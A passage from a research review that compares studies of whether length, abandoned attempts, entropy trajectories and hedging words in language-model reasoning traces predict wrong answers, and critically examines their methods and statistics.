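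They trained a 7B model with GRPO and with a variant that drops the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the division isn't needed for the rise. The rise is small, and about two fifths of it comes from TriviaQA. The test also doesn't explain why the gap is so much larger for the 32B models. Those models were trained, directly or through a predecessor, on traces written by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with GRPO, so they could have acquired the pattern by imitation.

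The token limit may matter more. Devic and colleagues stopped each response at 4,096 tokens. In Althoubi's study, which used different models, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,896 tokens on MMLU-Pro and 9,458 on GPQA-Diamond with reasoning on, but only 1,136 and 1,922 with it off. If Devic and colleagues' models behaved similarly, the limit would have cut off many traces from the reasoning models and few from the general-purpose one. Since truncated traces are long and usually count as wrong, this could account for part of the difference that Devic and colleagues attribute to training.

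Althoubi's study is the main challenge to their conclusion. It covers eight models, counting Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B twice each, with reasoning on and off. Each Qwen model has the same weights in both modes, so a difference between the modes can't come from training data or size. The other four are two Olmo-3-Think models, which reason at length, and two Gemma-3 models, which according to Althoubi had no reasoning training.

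The benchmarks are MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, 300 questions from MMLU-Pro and two sets of competition problems, 90 from AIME and 83 from AMC. The study includes AIME and AMC to separate the effects of subject and answer format, because they differ from MATH-500 in source but also have open-ended answers. With eight samples per question, the study has 74,944 traces. Althoubi computed twelve confidence signals for each trace, fitted combinations of them on MATH-500 only, and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole problems, because the eight answers to a problem are not independent.

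The next table gives the AUROC of length for each model. The last column is that AUROC minus the drop that Althoubi reports for the other four benchmarks taken together.

| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | no | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-3-12B | no | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 0.865 | 0.754 |
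| Olmo-3-Think-32B | yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.838 | 0.727 |

On MATH-500, the average is 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without, and the highest value belongs to a Gemma model. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be a stronger signal for the reasoning models, and counts this as a failed prediction. Truncation doesn't explain the Gemma result, since fewer than 1% of Gemma-3-27B's wrong traces on MATH-500 lack an answer. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the share is about a tenth. (On AIME, it reaches 31% for Olmo-3-Think-7B, so length AUROCs there partly reflect the token limit.)

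Althoubi attributes the difference to answer format. The AUROC for length was 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Althoubi argues that difficulty varies widely in competition mathematics, and length varies with it, but that length hardly varies on the benchmarks Devic and colleagues used. Lucky guesses also limit AUROC, which would lower the multiple-choice figures. Althoubi adds that the multiple-choice range contains every value Devic and colleagues report, but the October 2025 version of their paper has multiple-choice values as high as 0.829.

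Format can't explain everything, though. TriviaQA has open-ended answers, and with two of the three prompts, length reached only 0.61 for the general-purpose model but 0.73 to 0.85 for the reasoning models on the same questions. Althoubi's figures also give some support to Devic and colleagues. In the last column of the table, all four reasoning rows have higher values than all four of the others. The narrowest margin is only 0.009, and the column mixes easy and hard benchmarks, so this is weak evidence for an effect of reasoning.

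So length can be a strong signal on competition mathematics without reasoning training. The training may well strengthen the signal on other questions, unless the low token limit produced that result. Comparing a Qwen3 model with its thinking mode on and off can't settle this, because both modes have had the same training. A better test would run a model before and after reasoning training on the same open-ended problems, with a token limit that almost no trace reaches.

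### Where longer traces are no worse

Longer traces can also go with better scores. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) asks models to extract causal relationships from written passages and scores the result by its overlap with the correct set. Most models did slightly better when they wrote more. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 in the longest. Only Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 showed a statistically significant correlation between length and score, and both correlations were below 0.2. Being thorough may help on a task with many relationships to find, in which case a long trace would not suggest unreliable reasoning.

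*SELFDOUBT* describes trace length as an inconsistent signal across models, and some models are wordier than others. In *U-Space*, which pooled three models, the lengths on TriviaQA formed a second cluster because the models had different typical lengths. If the wordiest model in such a pool is also the weakest, long traces will be wrong more often even if length does not predict errors within any single model.

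Also, most of the comparisons so far are between traces for different questions. A user who has several traces for one question needs to know whether the longer ones are worse.

### Longer traces for the same question

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, three Qwen3 models and both gpt-oss models. The questions were all of GPQA-Diamond and 300 problems from HARP, a collection of US mathematics competition problems at six difficulty levels. This gave about 8,000 traces per model.

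Their main analysis removes the effect of the question. From each trace's length, they subtract the average trace length for that question. From its score (1 if correct, 0 if not), they subtract the model's average accuracy on that question. They then correlate the two differences across all traces, leaving out questions that the model always or never got right. For example, if a model gets a question right 75% of the time and its traces average 10,000 characters, a correct trace of 8,000 characters counts as −2,000 and +0.25.

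For most models on both benchmarks, shorter traces were more often correct. The pattern was clearest on the three hardest levels of HARP. Results on easier questions were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces. Length therefore reflects something besides question difficulty, at least on hard mathematics.

Feng and colleagues sampled every model except Claude at four temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.0. Their calculation removes the average for each question but not for each temperature, so if higher temperatures made traces both longer and less accurate, some of the correlation would come from the sampling settings.

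### Checking and abandoned attempts

Length alone doesn't show whether a trace makes steady progress or keeps returning to earlier material, so Feng and colleagues used two measures of apparent wandering. The first is the review ratio, the share of a trace given to rereading, checking, restating or withdrawing earlier material. They split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check", then had Llama 4 Maverick label each piece as review or progress, giving it the five pieces on either side as context.

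They compared the model's labels with their own for 30 long traces and found about 90% agreement. The model missed about a sixth of the text that people labelled as review, but rarely labelled progress as review. People labelled 64% of the text in those traces as review, so a lot of checking is normal for these models and isn't a sign of unreliable reasoning by itself.

For most models, among traces answering the same question, a lower review ratio was associated with higher accuracy. Claude 3.7 was an exception on mathematics, where its traces with more review were more often correct. A warning score that treats review as a sign of error would therefore tend to flag Claude 3.7's correct traces on those problems more than its incorrect ones.

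The second measure, the failed-step fraction, is the share of a trace's steps that belong to abandoned attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrites the trace as a graph, with one node per step and an arrow wherever one step uses the result of another. It marks the steps in abandoned attempts and draws each new attempt from the step the model went back to. A trace with 12 steps, three of them in an abandoned attempt, scores 0.25.

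A pink node marks a line of work that the model abandoned, whether or not the step was mathematically wrong. A trace with no pink nodes can still reach a wrong answer. The measure uses only text, but a second model must read every trace in full.

The failed-step fraction was the most consistent of the three measures. It had a significant negative correlation with accuracy within a question for all ten models on both benchmarks, including Claude on mathematics. The depth at which the first failed step occurred hardly mattered. For nearly all models on mathematics, accuracy was higher when the shortest path through the graph from problem to answer was longer. Good traces thus tended to have more steps that led toward the answer and fewer that didn't, and a plain count of steps would add the two together.

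These results depend on Claude's judgement of what failed. Feng and colleagues report that every graph compiled without error, but this shows only that the code was valid. Claude is given the end of the trace and may recognise a wrong answer, which could influence how it colours the earlier steps in the graph. Feng and colleagues respond that Claude was never given the correct answers, was asked only for a graph, and was the weakest of the tested models on mathematics. This makes such influence less likely on hard mathematics problems, but a model can sometimes spot an error in a solution it couldn't have produced.

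*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives less encouraging results for simple word counts. It compares right and wrong attempts while adjusting for trace length, model and item. The density of self-corrections had no reliable relationship with correctness in either of the two tasks it reports. Repeated five-word sequences, a rough measure of going in circles, were more common in wrong traces in only one task. Vocabulary variety differed significantly between right and wrong traces in both tasks, but wrong traces were more varied in one and less varied in the other. TRACT's assumption that vocabulary stabilises in a sound trace may therefore hold only for some tasks.

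### Choosing among 64 traces

Feng and colleagues then used each measure to select answers. They drew 64 traces per question for the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and for GPQA-Diamond, and took the answer from the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction, the shortest length or the lowest review ratio (for Claude, the highest review ratio).

Choosing traces by failed-step fraction raised accuracy on AIME by about 5 to 13 percentage points compared with choosing at random, and it helped every model on both benchmarks. Choosing the shortest trace also helped most models, though not gpt-oss-120b on AIME.

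With 30 problems, a gain of 5 to 13 points means solving between 1.5 and 4 more problems. The error bars come from resampling the 64 traces for each problem, so they don't show how much the gain would vary with a different set of problems. The comparison also left out the obvious alternative, a majority vote among the 64 answers, which needs no second model to read the traces.

The experiment confirms that the measure predicts correctness within a question, which is useful. The paper also presents it as evidence that failed steps cause errors, but the experiment only chooses between traces and doesn't change the steps in any of them. Failed steps would still predict correctness if they were a harmless by-product of confusion.

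When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 180 hard HARP problems, choosing Qwen's shortest trace or the one with the least review reduced its accuracy to 0. They suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training, but this is a strange explanation, because a memorised solution should be short and correct. Perhaps the shortest of the 64 traces was often empty or broken, which is a risk with any rule that picks the most extreme trace.

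### Removing the failed branches

Editing the trace is a stronger test of cause and effect. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong HARP traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, and located the first and last failed branches in each. For each branch, they cut the trace off where the branch ended and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted and with it replaced by a short summary. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

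| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. In three of the four rows, replacing it with a summary helped nearly as much, which suggests that the harm comes from the text of the failed attempt rather than the knowledge that it failed. Feng and colleagues conclude that an attempt continues to bias models after they drop it.

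The effect is probably real, but the experiment is likely to overstate it, because every trace in it had ended in a wrong answer. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of success before it tries a certain approach. Half the time the attempt leaves it with a 10% chance and half the time with a 50% chance, so on average the attempt does no harm. The traces that end wrong will include more of the first kind, in a ratio of 0.9 to 0.5. Among these traces, the chance of success from the end of the branch is

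$$\frac{0.9\times0.1+0.5\times0.5}{0.9+0.5}\approx0.24.$$

Deleting the branch would bring it back to 0.30, so removing something harmless on average would appear to add six points. One could measure this effect by making the same edit in traces chosen without regard to their final answer, or by deleting a stretch of equal length that Claude had not marked as failed.

Even at face value, the result supports a narrower claim than "wandering causes errors". It comes from two models on hard competition problems, and even without the branch, at most 36.4% of continuations succeeded.

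### Uneven progress along a trace

Other studies look at how certainty changes over the course of a trace. Most of them need token probabilities, so they are not text-only, but they test the same intuition as TRACT's features for uneven steps, that faulty reasoning, unlike sound reasoning, doesn't settle as it proceeds.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* found that, on average, uncertainty falls in a similar way along correct and incorrect traces, with differences only in certain stretches. Features of the uncertainty curve, such as its slope and how close it is to a straight line, predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five models on GSM8K and the logic problems in ProntoQA. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) divides each trace into ten equal parts to compare traces of different lengths. On AIME 2025, the model's confidence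 in its tokens rose more over correct traces than over incorrect ones.

Length can produce such patterns too. One popular method averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, scores each trace by its lowest average, and discards the lowest-scoring traces. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) tested it on 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems, using one small reasoning model. Length alone ranked the traces at least as well, and the confidence score did not help predict correctness after adjusting for length.

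This is because a longer trace contains more windows, so its lowest window will tend to be lower by chance. Length similarly affects any feature built on a maximum or minimum, including the longest step in TRACT. The study did find one difference that length didn't explain. Wrong traces had more rapid fluctuation from token to token, but the difference was too small to improve a vote among the samples.

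### Does uncertainty fall at every step?

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, measures uncertainty about the answer instead of about the next token. After each step of a trace, the model completes the solution five times from that point. If a fraction $p_a$ of the completions give the answer $a$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a.$$

Five identical answers give an entropy of 0, a split of four to one gives 0.50, and five different answers give 1.61. Zhao calls a trace monotone if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. The method uses no token probabilities, but the finished text alone is not enough, because the model has to continue from about five points in each trace. This brings the total to roughly 1,500 tokens per question.

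Monotone traces were more often right in every experiment:

| Model and benchmark | Questions | Right, monotone | Right, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K sample | 300 | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K sample | 300 | 72.3% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all of GSM8K | 1,319 | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 500 | 63.7% | 30.4% |

Accuracy also fell as the number of rises in entropy grew. On MATH-500, it was 63.7% with no rises, 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06), so Zhao concludes that the shape of the curve matters rather than its size.

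The size of the effect is uncertain. Three more runs of the first experiment, with different random seeds, gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, compared with 21.9 in the original run. Qwen2.5-7B also got 63% right on a random sample of 300 GSM8K problems but about 90% on the full set. Chance can't produce a difference that large, so something else in the set-up must have changed, but Zhao doesn't explain it.

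Longer traces have more chances to break the rule. Of the traces with at most three steps, 81.2% were monotone, compared with 64.7% of those with six or more. In the first sample of 300, Zhao adjusted for the number of steps and still found a modest correlation of 0.18 between monotonicity and correctness. But when Zhao used the signals to decide which questions to answer, length did just as well. The error rate averaged over all possible cut-offs, where lower is better, was 0.310 for length, 0.311 for monotonicity and 0.313 for the entropy after the last step. The dramatic pattern on MATH-500 is not adjusted for the number of steps, and a trace there must have at least three transitions between steps to have three or more rises.

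Five completions are also too few to show the shape of the curve reliably. Suppose a model stays 95% certain of one answer throughout its trace. All five completions then agree with probability $0.95^5\approx0.77$. At any given transition, the chance that a unanimous step precedes a divided one is about $0.77\times0.23\approx0.18$, and this counts as a rise although the model's certainty hasn't changed. The number of rises is therefore partly a noisy measure of how uncertain the model is overall.

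One of Zhao's robustness checks was certain to pass, for a similar reason. The result stays the same for every tolerance from 0 to 0.10. With five completions, the entropy can take only seven values, and the closest two are just over 0.10 apart, so no tolerance in that range can change the result.

A simple vote among three full samples used fewer tokens than monotonicity and was slightly more accurate. If the model answers only the 73.7% of questions that look safest, choosing them by agreement among the samples gives an accuracy of 70.6% with about 830 tokens per question, compared with 68.8% and about 1,500 tokens when choosing by monotonicity.

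In a related test on longer traces, Feng and colleagues cut traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at several points, told the model to conclude, and sampled eight answers at each point. The entropy of the answers fell along very similar curves at every level of difficulty and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. The difference was so small that they left the measure out of their correlation analysis. Their curves are averages, which could hide the individual rises that Zhao counts, but in both studies becoming certain was not a sign of being right.

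### Errors that do not wander

A model that misreads "per week" as "per day" in its first line can calculate from there without restarting, so its trace may be short and direct even though its answer is wrong. Features that measure hesitation would miss this error, and some of TRACT's features would make the trace look more reliable.

Such errors are common in Zhao's data. Monotone traces accounted for 69 of the 111 wrong answers (62%) in the first GSM8K sample, about 44% on the full benchmark and about 16% on MATH-500. Visible disruption thus accompanied a larger share of errors on the harder problems, which fits the stronger correlations that Feng and colleagues found on hard mathematics. A warning based on wandering may miss many of the few errors on easy problems, where users have the least reason to check.

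Entropy also fell by an average of 0.68 in Zhao's wrong traces and 0.59 in the right ones, so the wrong traces gained slightly more certainty. Zhao suggests that some wrong traces settle on an answer quickly while right ones take longer. The difference is too small to be a useful warning, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if errors generally came from a failure to converge.

Early commitment may also explain why the probability of the answer tokens got a negative weight in Althoubi's fitted combination of signals for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. The weight was negative for the other three reasoning models too. Althoubi suggests that the trace has settled the answer before the model writes it down, so the probability shows how firmly the model has committed to the answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Because the combinations also include agreement among samples,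 the negative weights mean that a confident answer was more suspect than a less confident one with equal support from the other signals. Confident answers were not necessarily wrong more often overall.

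## Observational studies of hedging language

Language models don't necessarily use words such as "maybe" and "guess" when an answer is likely to be wrong. These words look like a more direct sign of trouble than length because people use them to express doubt, and models learned them from human writing.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam and the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH, which go up to olympiad level. Their list of hedges contains verbs such as "might" and "seems", adverbs such as "possibly", and phrases such as "it appears that". It also contains words that often express no doubt in mathematics, including "should", "would", "almost" and "nearly".

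The last column of the next table gives an approximate AUROC calculated from each correlation, assuming that hedging rates in correct and incorrect traces are normally distributed with equal variance.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Correlation between hedging rate and accuracy | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Omni-MATH, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.59 |
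| Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1 | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.54 |

Traces with more hedging were less often right in all four cases, though the last correlation is not statistically significant and even the strongest makes hedging only a weak warning sign. The correlations for Humanity's Last Exam are smaller partly because so few answers there are right, which limits how large a correlation can get.

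### Words that go with wrong answers

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also looked at individual words, dividing the accuracy of the traces that contain each common word by the overall accuracy. Averaged over the four combinations of model and benchmark, this ratio was 0.59 for "complexity", 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck" and 0.72 for "hard". The ratio for "guess" was lowest in DeepSeek-R1's traces on Omni-MATH, at 0.42. The model solved 72.5% of the problems overall, but about 30% of those where its trace contained the word.

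Many of the words with low ratios are not hedges. "Constraint", "combination" and "position" are also near the top of the list, probably because they occur in certain kinds of hard problem. Words as ordinary as "an", "on" and "be" are further down, with ratios of 0.96 or 0.97. Length can produce such ratios on Omni-MATH, where accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 points lower for Claude with each additional 1,000 words.

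Length can't be the whole explanation, though. On Humanity's Last Exam, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no relationship between length and accuracy, and the ratio for "an" was 0.99 for both models, yet the ratios for "guess" were 0.69 and 0.76. The 95% margins for "guess" were 0.29 and 0.23, so the intervals only just exclude 1. The researchers also picked such words out of a large vocabulary because their ratios were low.

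The authors also tested a simple rule that marks an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words. On Omni-MATH, the rule flagged 61% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones. Since 29% of answers were wrong, about 45% of the flags would be right. On Humanity's Last Exam, it flagged 66% of wrong answers and 44% of right ones. About 94% of those flags would be right, but flagging every answer would be right 91% of the time. The second test used only 140 traces. The authors also seem to have chosen the words using all of the data, so neither result shows how well the rule would work on new questions.

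They acknowledge that the words may simply be more common on harder problems. Their data support this, since the median share of hedged sentences was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam.

### The hedge-to-verify ratio

A model that writes "maybe the sign is wrong" and then checks the sign is in a better position than one that carries on regardless. *SELFDOUBT* is based on this distinction. Its score compares the number of hedges in a single trace with the number of phrases that signal checking, using separate word lists for each model. The authors build the lists in three steps:

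1. They ask four language models, five times each, for 50 words that an uncertain speaker uses and 50 that a speaker uses when testing an answer. They keep the words that most of the models give consistently. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a word as a list of numbers, then picks the ten most typical words of each kind. The hedges include "possibly", "maybe" and "seems", and the checking words include "check", "recheck" and "prove".
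2. They take 90 traces from the model they want to monitor, without looking at which ones are right, and collect every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them.
3. They compare each phrase $g$ with the average hedge $c_{\text{hedge}}$ and the average checking word $c_{\text{verify}}$:

$$\Delta(g)=\cos(g,c_{\text{verify}})-\cos(g,c_{\text{hedge}}).$$

The cosine measures how similar two meanings are. The authors put phrases with a high enough $\Delta$ on the checking list and those with a low enough $\Delta$ on the hedge list, and they discard the rest. They set both thresholds by hand for each model.

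For a trace with $h$ hedges and $v$ checking phrases, the ratio is

$$\text{HVR}=\frac{h}{v+1}.$$

Six hedges and two checks give a ratio of 2, while six hedges and no checks give 6. Adding 1 to the number of checks in the denominator prevents division by zero. The ratio depends less on length than a plain count of hedges does, because checks also accumulate in a long trace. A trace with three hedges and one check scores 1.5, and one twice as long with the same proportion of hedges to checks scores 2. If the model never checks anything, the ratio equals the number of hedges.

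The full score also uses the confidence that the model states with its answer, $V$:

$$s=z(-\text{HVR})+z(V).$$

Here $z$ subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which puts the two quantities on the same scale. A high $s$ is a reason to trust the answer.

The authors tested seven models on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which makes 21 combinations. They had full traces from two Qwen3 models and both gpt-oss models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they had only the reasoning summaries that the providers release. The table gives mean AUROCs.

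| Score | All 21 | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio plus stated confidence (full score) | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Length plus stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled answers | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Length alone | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

The ratio beat length in 15 of the 21 combinations, but its lead comes from two of the benchmarks. Averaged over the seven models, the ratio scored 0.729 to length's 0.646 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.786 to 0.690 on MMLU-Pro, but 0.738 to 0.751 on GPQA-Diamond. Some BIG-Bench Hard tasks need more writing than others regardless of how well the model does, which could lower length's score more than the ratio's.

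The most important comparison for the full score is with length plus stated confidence, since both include the model's own rating. The full score leads by 0.014, which isn't statistically significant. That lead may also be slightly too large, because the authors chose to start from ten seed words of each kind after finding that this number gave the highest mean AUROC on these same benchmarks. With the other numbers they tried, the lead would have been between 0.005 and 0.011. On full traces alone, the lead was 0.032 and significant, but on summaries the full score did slightly worse.

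### Traces without any hedges

In *SELFDOUBT*, 1,384 of the 5,455 traces had no hedges, and 96.1% of those were correct.

| Model | Share of traces without hedges | Share of these that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 90.3% |
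| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 57.1% |
| All | 25.4% | 96.1% |

The Gemini figure is based on seven traces. The paper attributes Gemini's low share to sparse summaries, but one would expect a sparse summary to contain fewer hedges, not more. Gemini also had the lowest threshold for counting a phrase as a hedge, so its list may include ordinary phrases.

The paper reports that a two-stage system built on its score is right on 89.7% of the questions it answers, 9.2 points more than with no filter, which implies that the models were right about 80.5% of the time overall. Hedge-free traces, at 96.1%, were therefore about 16 points more accurate than traces overall. Some of this difference may reflect which model wrote the trace, because Claude and Grok supplied 60% of the hedge-free traces but only 29% of all traces.

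The presence of a hedge is much less informative than its absence. Accuracy was 80.5%, which left about 1,060 wrong answers, and only 54 of those came from hedge-free traces. Flagging every trace with a hedge would therefore catch about 95% of wrong answers, but also about 70% of right ones. Only a quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with a fifth of all answers.

One author examined the 54 errors by hand and judged eight to be genuine. Thirty came from faulty answer keys or grading, such as marking "false" wrong because the key had "False", and 16 came from ambiguous questions. The paper therefore gives a corrected accuracy of 99.4%, or 98.3% if the ambiguous cases count as errors.

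These corrected figures shouldn't be compared with 80.5%, because nobody checked the roughly 1,010 errors in traces that did contain hedges. Faulty answer keys must affect some of those too, so the same correction would raise overall accuracy. Nor did anyone check whether some of the 1,330 answers marked right were wrong. The paper's primary result is the raw 96.1%, which is the fairer number. The models' average stated confidence in the eight genuine errors was 97.8%, so the other half of the score would have missed them as well.

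Length might explain part of the hedge-free result. Suppose a model hedges at random, once every 500 words on average, whether or not it is right. A 200-word trace then has a 67% chance of containing no hedge, and a 2,000-word trace has a 2% chance. Accepting hedge-free traces would mostly mean accepting short ones. Accepting the same number of each model's shortest traces and comparing the accuracy would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

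### Is hedging just length?

Althoubi argues that hedge counts are really a measure of length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedges such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" had an AUROC of 0.807. The part of this count that length didn't predict had an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length lowered the AUROC less, to 0.611.

Two further results in the paper seem to support the objection but are hard to interpret. For Gemma-3-12B, removing the effect of length lowered the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148. This drop may be an artefact rather than evidence that right answers had far more hedges than wrong ones of the same length. If most of Gemma's traces contain no hedges, subtracting a prediction based on length leaves little except length with its sign reversed. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model on MATH-500, so reversed length would score 0.107,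 close to the reported 0.148. The problem should be much smaller for Qwen3-8B if its hedges are common.

Hedging also got a weight near zero in nearly all of Althoubi's fitted combinations of six signals. Agreement among samples got by far the largest weight for most models. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, length had a weight of only −0.015, so the small weight on hedging doesn't show that length replaced it.

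*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* provides the clearest evidence on the other side. After adjustment for trace length, model and question, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles with coloured grids (p = 0.0007). On Cortes, a set of yes-or-no questions about how things relate to each other, the estimate was 0.82, but so uncertain that the true difference could easily be zero. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, too few to show whether hedging matters there.

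Even the H-ARC result is limited, because each model answered each puzzle only once. The comparison within a puzzle is therefore between different models, not between several attempts by one model. Adjusting for model removes average differences in style and ability, but a particular puzzle may still be hard for a particular model, causing it both to hedge and to fail.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Althoubi tested hedging on competition mathematics, where length is an unusually strong signal and leaves little for hedges to add. On the mostly multiple-choice questions in *SELFDOUBT*, length is a weaker signal and the ratio did better. Studies that measured hedge density also found roughly similar effects, with an AUROC of 0.611 in Althoubi's data and about 0.54 to 0.65 in those of Vanhoyweghen and colleagues. A plain count of hedges mostly measures length on long mathematical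 traces, but hedge density probably carries a small signal of its own. None of these studies tested whether hedges accumulate towards the end of a trace, which TRACT's HedgeSlope measures.

### Telling words depend on training

Althoubi and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* include "wait" in their lists of hedges, but Vanhoyweghen and colleagues leave it out. The word could just as well signal the kind of checking that lowers the score in *SELFDOUBT*.

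*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared three reasoning models that were built on Qwen2.5-32B but trained differently. R1-32B learned from about 800,000 examples and s1.1-32B from about 1,000, and both sets included reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B was trained differently from both and on a much larger scale. The study measured the probability that each model gave to particular words at the start of a new paragraph, which requires access to token probabilities.

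In R1-32B, "wait" had an average probability of 25.75% in wrong traces and 15.40% in right ones. It was also among the five words most associated with errors in s1.1-32B, but not in QwQ-32B, where "alternatively" had the largest difference (17.75% in wrong traces and 7.81% in right ones). "Wait" may still be informative in QwQ-32B, since the list includes only the top five words. "The" at the start of a paragraph was associated with right answers in R1-32B and with wrong ones in QwQ-32B. Nearly the same words distinguished wrong traces from right ones in the versions of R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Training therefore seems to affect which words are informative more than size does.

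Even within one model, "wait" has more than one use, and a word count doesn't distinguish them. Hwang and colleagues tracked how probable the correct answer was at each point in a trace and often found a sudden jump. Before the jump, "wait" usually introduced a change of approach, while after it, when the answer was in effect already settled, "wait" introduced another check.

This is a reason to give each model its own list, as *SELFDOUBT* does. With only the general seed words, the ratio's AUROC on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.834 to 0.700 for Claude and from 0.720 to 0.678 for Grok. The full score barely changed on average, because stated confidence made up for the loss.

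The lists transfer between sets of questions better than between models. The authors rebuilt them from 90 traces on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, and applied them to the original three benchmarks. The AUROC of the full score fell by less than 0.01 for six of the seven models and by 0.04 for Gemini. But the full score is a weak test of transfer, because half of it doesn't depend on the lists. It was also less sensitive than the ratio to the hand-set thresholds. When the authors scaled these by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, the full score's AUROC varied by 2.5 points and the ratio's by 12.6.

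### Hedges in explanations and final answers

Many users never see a trace, so it would be useful if hedges in the text they do see were informative. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied short explanations that models gave for their decisions. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled what teachers did in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for a reason. The models produced 30,300 labels with explanations, and the researchers compared these labels with those of trained educators.

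Tentative words such as "might" and "could" were denser in explanations of wrong labels than in explanations of correct ones, by a factor of five according to the paper's abstract. Contrast words such as "but" and "however" were about equally common in both. TRACT includes contrast words in its list of hedges, and this result counts against doing so.

Some of these words may not express the model's own doubt. In the paper's main example of hedging, Gemini gave a wrong label, and its explanation described a pupil's idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". The doubt there is the pupil's. Explanations of classroom talk will often repeat other people's uncertainty, and counting words can't distinguish it from the model's.

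Ahtisham and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from all the words in an explanation whether the label was right. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds, was 0.83. The other reported figures imply that about 54% of cases were positive, so calling every case positive would score 0.70. Much of the improvement over that score probably comes from words that don't express doubt. For the label "restating", for example, "verbatim" was a sign that the label was right, and "clarify" was a sign that it was wrong, because clarifying something is not restating it. The researchers also appear to have split the data at random, which can put one model's explanation of a remark in the training set and another model's explanation of the same remark in the test set. The classifier did worse on Claude's explanations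 (0.75) than on those of GPT-5 and o3 (above 0.85).

Hedging in final answers gives even less information about whether they are correct. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The rate for wrong answers ranged from 17.5% for Nemotron 3 Super to 39.2% for Gemma 4 31B. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedges were too rare to separate right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.56).

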